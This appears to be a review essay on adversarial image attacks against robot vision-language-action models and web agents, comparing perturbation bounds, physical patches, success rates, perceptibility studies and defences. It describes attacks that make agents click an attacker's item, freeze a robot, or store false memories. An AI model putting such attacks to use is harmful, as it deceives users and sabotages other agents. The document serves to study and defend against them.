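Most attacks on vision-language-action models, like older attacks on game-playing agents, let the attacker change the whole camera image. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that changes of up to 4/255 reduced task success to nearly zero in some groups of tasks, and that changes of up to 8/255 did so in several. But the number of search steps increased with the bound, so a more thorough search may explain part of this trend. The paper's pictures exaggerate the perturbations for clarity, so readers can't use them to judge visibility.

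*FreezeVLA* (2025) describes an attack, with the same bound of 4/255, that makes a robot stop acting regardless of the instruction it receives. The tests cover three models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for robot arms. If researchers recorded only whether the robot finished its task, they could not distinguish a frozen arm from one that knocked over a glass.

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites a result at a larger bound, in which a PGD attack at 16/255 cut the success rate of OpenVLA, a widely studied model, from 95% to under 5% on LIBERO. The paper calls this perturbation imperceptible to humans. That is doubtful if the images are compared side by side, since people in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment called 39% of photograph pairs different at half that bound. Someone standing next to the robot would not notice the perturbation, because they don't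 see the camera image.

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* proves that a model's capability and robustness, both measured as amounts of information, can't together exceed a fixed budget. If that budget were tight, better training could not keep increasing both. For current models, though, the budget is too large by about 1,000 nats (about 1,400 bits), mainly because an image can carry far more information than the seven numbers that specify a robot's movement. The theorem therefore can't predict how much performance a robot would have to give up for robustness today.

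A visitor to a robot's workshop can leave an object on the table but can't change every pixel of the camera image by four levels. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a patterned ball 3 cm across lowered the average success of two models, RDT and π0, by 31.2% to 39.9% over 13 tasks. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a test on a real arm, with a printed pattern 18 cm square mounted facing the camera. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

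Anyone in the room could see an adversarial object placed in a robot's view. The pixel-norm bound ε isn't useful for such objects, because even a blank card would change the pixels it covers by many grey levels. To measure how much of the harm comes from the object's pattern, researchers need to compare it with an ordinary object of the same size in the same place.

### Limits on area and limits on pixel change

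The table shows what each attacker may change. Two of the attacks have a limit on size but none on pixel values.

| Study | What the attacker may change | ε in grey levels | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One picture, under 5% of the page | 16 | The attacker's goal is met at the end |
| Dai and colleagues | One region, about 10% of the page | 16, for part of the change | The agent names the attacker's action and page element |
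| Han and colleagues | One picture on the page | 16; also 8 and 32 | The browser clicks the attacker's item |
| Bouzidi and colleagues | The whole of a user's picture | 16 | A later answer reflects the false content |
| *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks* | The camera image | 4 and 8 | The robot fails its task |
| *FreezeVLA* | The camera image | 4 | The robot stops acting |
| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* | A ball 3 cm across | No limit | The robot fails its task |
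| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* | A printed pattern 18 cm square | No limit | The robot fails its task |

If the attacker changes a fraction *a* of an observation's *d* values by the full ε, the L2 norm of the change is ε√(*ad*) and the L1 norm is ε*ad*. Changing 5% of a page by 16 grey levels gives the same L2 norm as changing the whole page by about 3.6 levels (16 × √0.05), and the same L1 norm as changing the whole page by 0.8 levels (16 × 0.05).

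Picture size and ε both affect the attack's success rate. In the picture-size experiment by Han and colleagues, shrinking the picture from 10% of the screenshot to 2% at the same ε lowered the success rate by about 35 percentage points. That is a larger drop than they found in their shopping tasks when they halved ε from 16 to 8. But shrinking the picture also makes the product less prominent, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the attacker having fewer pixels to perturb.

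The bound in MIRAGE covers only part of the change. Dai and colleagues add noise to the darkest 30% of the pixels in the region, which is less than 3% of the page, and limit the noise to 16/255. They also redraw the region's picture with a diffusion model, without a pixel limit, so the final picture can differ from the original by much more than 16 levels. On one model, the full attack made the agent write the intended reply 95.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the noise alone.

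### What a visitor sees

A shopper has no original to compare with a listing's picture, so the seller only needs the picture to look unsuspicious. A faint speckle may pass for poor compression, which is common in product photographs. But the user in the memory study may have taken the photo minutes earlier, and might notice a change if the assistant displayed its stored copy.

Dai and colleagues showed 30 participants ten pairs of screenshots each and asked which screenshot in each pair looked malicious. One had been attacked with MIRAGE and the other with an older method. According to the results table, participants chose MIRAGE in 22 of the 300 comparisons, although the text gives the number as 8. Four of the five older methods put visible text or a pop-up on the page, and the fifth covered the whole page with noise. The study therefore shows that MIRAGE is less conspicuous than these methods,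 but no pair included a clean page, so it doesn't show whether people would notice MIRAGE among clean pages.

Adversarial noise is easier to see on plain backgrounds, which lack the texture that would hide it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can leave a noticeable patch on a simple, light-coloured background, and they show an example.

A seller may not need to keep an image close to any original, because shopping sites let sellers choose their own photographs, with any lighting, packaging or props. If a busy pattern on a box steered the agent, the pattern could be plainly visible and the picture would still look ordinary. The patterned ball would also look ordinary in a room where people leave things on tables. An L-infinity bound excludes these attacks, though they might suit the attacker as well as faint noise.

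### The bound as a common yardstick

Testing web agents and robots with a norm bound is still worthwhile, partly because it helps separate an agent's mistakes from ordinary fraud. A seller of cheap headphones who uploads a photo of an expensive pair would deceive a person too. If the seller instead adds faint noise to a photo that still shows the cheap pair, and the agent takes it for the expensive one, the error is the agent's. With a bound of 16 levels, a person can usually still recognize the product in a clear photograph, but not always, since patterned changes of that size can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

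A shared bound also lets researchers compare attacks, such as WebMirage and the older method. Anyone can check the bound by subtracting the original image from the altered one, but checking that an image looks ordinary takes a panel of viewers.

Tests of defences also need to hold the attack fixed. At ε = 16/255, Han and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered WebMirage's success rate from 91.9% to 75.2% and slight blurring lowered it to 82.5%. Three defences that look for injected text, inconsistent captions or risky actions left it at 86.5% or higher. Giving the items on the page random labels cut the attack's success rate on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agent then chose correctly only 15.9% of the time without an attack. Bouzidi and colleagues got better results with a much stronger blur, which reduced the success rate of their second attack on GPT-4o-mini from 35.9%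 to 15.6% with little effect on the quality of other answers. Both studies used the same ε, so the noise limit can't explain the contrast, but the tasks and the strength of the blur differed.

Comparing attacks on web agents and robots requires both the per-pixel bound ε and the share of the image the attacker can change. A bound of 16/255 on a web page allows four times as much change per pixel as 4/255 on a robot's camera image. If the web attacker controls only 5% of the page, however, the root-mean-square change over the whole screenshot is at most 3.6 grey levels, slightly less than the 4 levels allowed on the robot's image. Papers could report this root-mean-square change alongside ε.
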